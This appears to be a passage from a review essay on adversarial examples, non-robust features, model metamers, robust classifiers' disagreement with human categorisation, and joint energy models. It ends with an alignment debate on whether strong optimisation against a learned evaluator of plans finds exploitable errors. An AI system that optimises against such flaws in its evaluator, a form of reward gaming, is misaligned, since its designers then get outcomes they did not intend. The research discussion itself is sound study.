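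However, a prompt can't always be recovered from the text a model writes, because different prompts can give exactly the same continuation, as Rakotonirina and colleagues' interchangeable tokens show. The hidden states do differ. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of models with up to three billion parameters. The classifiers reliably distinguished garbled prompts from the readable prompts they imitated, even though the outputs were similar.

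A model's full next-token probabilities contain more information about its prompt than the text it generates. Earlier researchers trained separate networks to reconstruct prompts from these probabilities, but the reconstructions were usually approximate. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt in principle, though they leave an efficient method for recovering it to future work.

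## What do noise-like samples show about what a network has learned?

Like garbled prompts, noise-like images can contain information that people can't read. Some of their patterns are real regularities that help classify photographs. Others are accidents of a particular training run, because the data leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. Networks are also insensitive to many differences that people see, so an image can match a photograph in everything a network responds to and still look nothing like it to a person. Adversarial training brings networks closer to human vision, but even highly robust classifiers classify images differently from people when the images are designed to expose those differences.

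### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial changes contain anything true about the classes. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

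$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid non-robust features, since they lower the loss as well as any others. To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the labels look wrong:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
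2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier calls it a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Store the altered photograph with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The targets were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog as a cat. Random targets have no relation to the object that people see. Under a fixed rule, the visible object does predict the label, but a network that learned this relation would get almost every test photograph wrong.

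Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and added a control using changes that fooled one network but did not affect the answers of networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
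|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool one network only, random targets | Not tested | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool one network only, fixed rule | Not tested | 7.8% |

The new networks could only have reached these accuracies by using the faint changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs. With random targets, visible features that the attack strengthened may account for a small part of the result. Under the fixed rule, relying on visible features would lower accuracy, so they can't explain the 43.7%.

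The control shows that a new network learns nothing from some adversarial changes, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. The bugs are also fragile. After small random rotations, crops and colour changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label, but only 3.9% of the bugs did. Most of the other bugs went back to the correct label.

Bugs were common only when attacks made very small changes to the image. Crawford and colleagues measured how much each attack shifted the other networks' answers, compared with how much those answers usually differ between photographs of the two classes. When each pixel could change by up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks shifted the answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. When larger changes are allowed, attacks mostly use patterns that several networks share.

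These experiments started from photographs, so they don't directly test images that a search builds from noise. The closest evidence is Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier result, in which a second network recognised most of the samples that gradient ascent drew from an ordinary classifier. Those samples must have contained patterns that both networks had learned.

A gradient search can exaggerate a real pattern until it looks like noise. Ilyas and colleagues analyse this with two Gaussian classes. If a feature has mean +μ in one class and −μ in the other, with variance σ² in both, the best classifier gives it a weight of 2μ/σ². Suppose a visible feature has μ = 1 and σ = 1, and a faint one has μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.05. A classifier using only the visible feature would be right 84% of the time, and one using only the faint feature 98%. The features' weights are 2 and 80, so each gradient step moves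 the faint feature 40 times as far. By the time the visible feature has moved by 0.1, the faint one has moved by 4, or 80 standard deviations, and the image no longer resembles either class.

In a slightly simplified version of this model, they proved that adversarial training makes the classifier act as if each feature had the larger variance

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + c + \sqrt{c\,\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

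where c grows with the strength of the attack. With c = 0.1, the two weights become 1.68 and 1.71, so a search would change both features about equally.

### Behaviour that the data leave open

Photographs are too complicated for anyone to say exactly which of their patterns belong to the data distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem with artificial data. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. The data look the same in every direction, so only the distance from the centre matters. If a trained network treats one direction differently from another, the difference must come from the particular training points, the initial weights or the training process, rather than from the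 data distribution.

One network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points and made no errors on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors by searching along the spheres. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold, so being off the manifold can't explain adversarial examples in general. The network also confidently classified some points well outside both spheres, more than 2 from the centre, as belonging to the inner sphere.

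A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. After a rotation of the input, its output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

and a positive output means "outer sphere". The network is always right only if every coefficient α_i lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. But at a random point on the inner sphere, the individual z_i² vary widely around an average of 1/500. Over 500 directions these variations mostly cancel, so the sum is usually close to the average of the coefficients. To be right almost always, the network only needs that average to be near the middle of the range and the coefficients not to differ too much.

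Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points and estimated its error rate at below one in ten billion, even though at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. A single low coefficient is enough to produce strange answers far from the data. If α_i is 0.2, the network assigns every point on the i-th axis within 1/√0.2, or about 2.2, of the origin to the inner sphere.

Training the same network on fresh points throughout produced a perfect solution, so more data removed the errors in this case. But when the network started from a perfect solution and trained on the million points, its average loss fell while adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps.

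A perfect classifier of the spheres would still be a poor sampler. The sum above is smallest when every z_i is zero, so the network is most confident in assigning the centre to the inner sphere, even though there are no data there.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on the sphere must be close to most points unless they are extremely rare. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

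$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 1% errors and 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10, whatever the network. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a small cap around one pole has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the area.

This geometry doesn't account for the errors of image classifiers. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average of 6.59 away from them. For a real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was only 1.3. The errors were much closer than the geometry requires, so the network's learned features or its training must have contributed.

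Image classifiers also have accidental errors, such as the random pattern that leftover initial weights add to the gradient and the bugs that make an attack work on only one network. Crawford and colleagues made such bugs rarer by training with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 3/255, the share that barely affected other networks fell from about 40% to 16%. But the change needed to exploit shared patterns had an average length of 0.38 with or without this method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. Accidental errors and shared non-robust features therefore seem to be separate weaknesses, although Crawford and colleagues think that adversarial examples probably range continuously between them.

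### Differences that networks ignore

In colour vision, two lights are metamers if they differ physically but look the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks. They chose a natural image and a layer of a network, started from noise, and changed the noise until that layer responded as it did to the natural image. The result is a model metamer, an input that produces the same responses as the original at that layer and every later one. In tests, people could generally recognise metamers from early layers, but often found those from late layers completely unrecognisable.

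Late layers allow more metamers because each layer receives only the output of the previous one. Any image that matches a photograph at layer 3 also matches it at layer 4, but the reverse need not hold, so the set of matching images can only grow with depth. Some of this growth is desirable, because a dog detector should respond the same way to a dog on the left and a dog on the right. But the set also includes images in which people see no dog.

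An ordinary search raises a single class output, which leaves almost everything about the image open. Each metamer has to reproduce a whole layer of responses to one particular photograph, so a vague target can't be the reason these images look wrong.

Some of what a network ignores is specific to that network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers closely followed how well other networks recognised them. This fits the earlier finding of Lukas and colleagues that matching several convolutional networks at once produced recognisable images, while matching only one did not.

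Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues connects metamers with the patterns that people can't see. They changed a photograph of one thing until a network's last hidden layer responded to it roughly as it did to a target photograph of something else. The result still looked like the starting photograph when they used an ordinary network, but looked more like the target when they used a robust one. They then trained new networks on these images, using the labels of the target photographs.

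Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10. Training on images from the ordinary network gave 81.5% accuracy on normal test photographs, and training on images from the robust network gave 84.5%. So the ordinary network's images contained nearly as much usable information about the classes, even though people would call most of their labels wrong. The ordinary network had ignored the object people see and responded to patterns that identify the class.

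### Do robust classifiers share human categories?

Adversarial training suppresses the faint patterns, so the remaining features might be the ones people use. Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment that supports this. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) trained classifiers against attacks with a total length of up to 1, 3 or 10, then used the classifiers to design larger changes, up to a length of 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes altered which animal people reported seeing when shown the photographs for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of length 30 had no effect.

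An earlier study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) gave more mixed results. They used networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to create controversial stimuli, which are images designed to make two classifiers confidently disagree. People tended to agree with the robust network when the other was ordinary, but when both were robust, people often couldn't recognise the image.

An unrecognisable image is a poor test of where people draw the line between two classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore used the image generator BigGAN to keep the images object-like. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two transformers. For each image, they chose two of the networks, F and G, and two classes, A and B, and adjusted the generator's input to minimise

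$$-\log p_F(A \mid x) - \log p_G(B \mid x)$$

The loss is low only when F is confident that the image shows A and G is confident that it shows B. An evolutionary search, which used no gradients, produced 1,008 images from eight classes, such as lions, race cars and container ships. Sixty people then chose between the two candidate classes, and ten people judged each image.

Each network's answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed on an image, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

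The average had to be 50% because the two networks gave opposite answers, so every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. One network could still have agreed with people's choices most of the time. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, such a network would have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, but none of the four networks scored close to that.

The four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed around other networks, which are a less severe test. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, less than the 81.3% agreement between two people. The robust networks had still learned something about these categories that people share.

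Gaziv and colleagues' result is compatible with this because their experiment tested something different. They started from a photograph and asked whether a change that moves a network towards another class also moves people towards it. For that to happen, the network and people need to share only some features. A robust network responds weakly to faint patterns, so the most efficient way to change its classification is often to change visible parts of the animal.

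Reznik and colleagues instead searched for images on which two networks disagree, so at least one of the two must also disagree with most people. These images didn't have to be close to any photograph. The four networks had trained against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, which allows a total length of at most about 6, and adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network how to classify images beyond its limit. People still classify many of those images consistently.

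Across the 17 additional classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest correlation, and the networks also differed in training data and method.

### Learning labels and images together

If the problem is that a classifier learns only labels, learning the distribution of images as well might help. Human comparisons of classifiers and image generators had been hard to interpret, because the networks also differed in architecture and training data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept these fixed. They trained joint energy models, which use a classifier's logits to model both labels and images, to maximise

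$$\alpha\, r\, \mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

Here r rescales the image term so that both terms influence the weights by similar amounts. With α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and with α = 1 it learns only the images. The researchers trained 11 versions across this range and compared them with people in six ways. The table shows which generative share α came closest to human behaviour.

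| Human behaviour | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture people find informative | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which errors people make on distorted photographs | 0.5–0.6 |
| Whether people go by shape or texture | 0.5–0.6 |
| How similar two distorted image patches look | 0.6 |
| How much people disagree about CIFAR-10 labels | 0.8 |

A mixed network always performed best. The shape test is the most directly relevant to noise-like samples, since it measures whether a network relies on an object's overall form or its fine detail. Each picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People go by shape about 96% of the time, and the best mixed networks did so nearly 70%, well above the ordinary classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50.

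Chang Ortega and colleagues then ran Langevin sampling on these pictures before classifying them. This raised the share of answers based on shape in networks with α of 0.3 or more, but made almost no difference with α = 0. Learning the images had changed the energy so that sampling preserved the overall shape and weakened conflicting texture, whereas sampling with an ordinary classifier's energy did not have this effect.

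They suggest that a classifier can lower its loss by using any local texture that predicts the label, while a model of images also has to account for how the parts fit together. This fits the 2020 study of controversial stimuli, in which models that learned about images as well as labels predicted human judgements better than pure classifiers. Neither result covers the kind of images Reznik and colleagues used. The ImageNet versions of the joint models also worked on a compressed code from a pretrained autoencoder, though using that autoencoder without joint training gave worse results.

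### The dispute in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether the errors that adversarial examples expose are temporary flaws or a lasting danger. Davis traces the disagreement to a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in any function it learns, meaning inputs that look typical but on which the function doesn't do what its designers intended. He didn't think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, and he expected a powerful intelligence to be able to find them.

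Christiano replied that classifying every small variation of a natural image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough of both. The two-sphere experiment supports part of this, since the simple network became perfect with enough data. But that case is unusually easy, because the network's formula can express the true rule exactly.

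A related argument concerns human values. Some early writers on alignment feared that an AI system given a description of human values would be disastrous if the description left out a single one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence. Davis cites Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic human faces. A programmer writing rules for drawing faces might forget the nostrils, but a diffusion model trained on photographs includes them. Perhaps AI systems could learn human values from data in the same way, without anyone listing them.

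A commenter on Davis's essay objected that generating faces means drawing another example from a distribution the model has already seen many times, where nobody would expect strange edge cases. Searching for the highest-scoring input is a different task. Suppose, for example, that a network judges plans correctly except for one in a million, to which it wrongly gives a top score. A sample of 100 typical plans has about a 0.01% chance of including one of these errors, but a search through ten million plans for the highest score will almost certainly find one.

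Sampling can run into the same errors if it is conditioned on something rare enough. Suppose one plan in 100 is truly excellent and earns a top score. Then only about one in 10,000 top-scoring plans is an error. But if truly excellent plans are one in a billion, about 99.9% of top-scoring plans are errors. The network is equally accurate on typical plans in both cases. In the discussion of Davis's essay, one commenter said that sampling under a sufficiently unlikely condition becomes equivalent to optimisation. Another replied that training can't guarantee sensible results under such a condition, because the training data contain almost no examples of it.

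Realistic faces are therefore good evidence about typical samples but weak evidence about what happens under strong optimisation, which is what Yudkowsky's squiggles concern. Davis drew the same distinction and warned that a function that evaluates actions correctly on natural inputs may fail when it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones. Still, Davis took the results of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, could remove the squiggles.

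Two years later, results from Reznik and colleagues made that clue look weaker. They attacked some of the most robust classifiers available, and a search without gradients still found many object-like images that the classifiers labeled differently than people did. This doesn't refute Christiano's prediction, which was about networks with enough capacity and data, because nobody knows how much would be enough.

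Other commenters doubted that adversarial training could be extended from images to plans. The method assumes that an image keeps its label when it changes by less than a set amount, and nobody has a comparable rule for plans or states of the world. Asking people to judge each case would be slow and expensive, and people may also be fooled by adversarial examples. One commenter argued that some categories, such as profitable business plans, have boundaries too intricate for any learner to learn exactly. Another participant answered that a boundary needn't be smooth to be learnable, and that a network's errors on artificial plans would show a limit of the learning method, not of the subject.

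Scale may narrow the gap between networks and people. Commenters pointed to a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters that relied on shape 87% of the time, close to the human figure of 96%. They disagreed about whether size alone explained this or whether its designers had also aimed for more human-like vision. Whatever the cause, a high score on that test wouldn't settle whether the network recognizes images as people do, because the test uses a fixed set of pictures and doesn't search for ones the network gets wrong.
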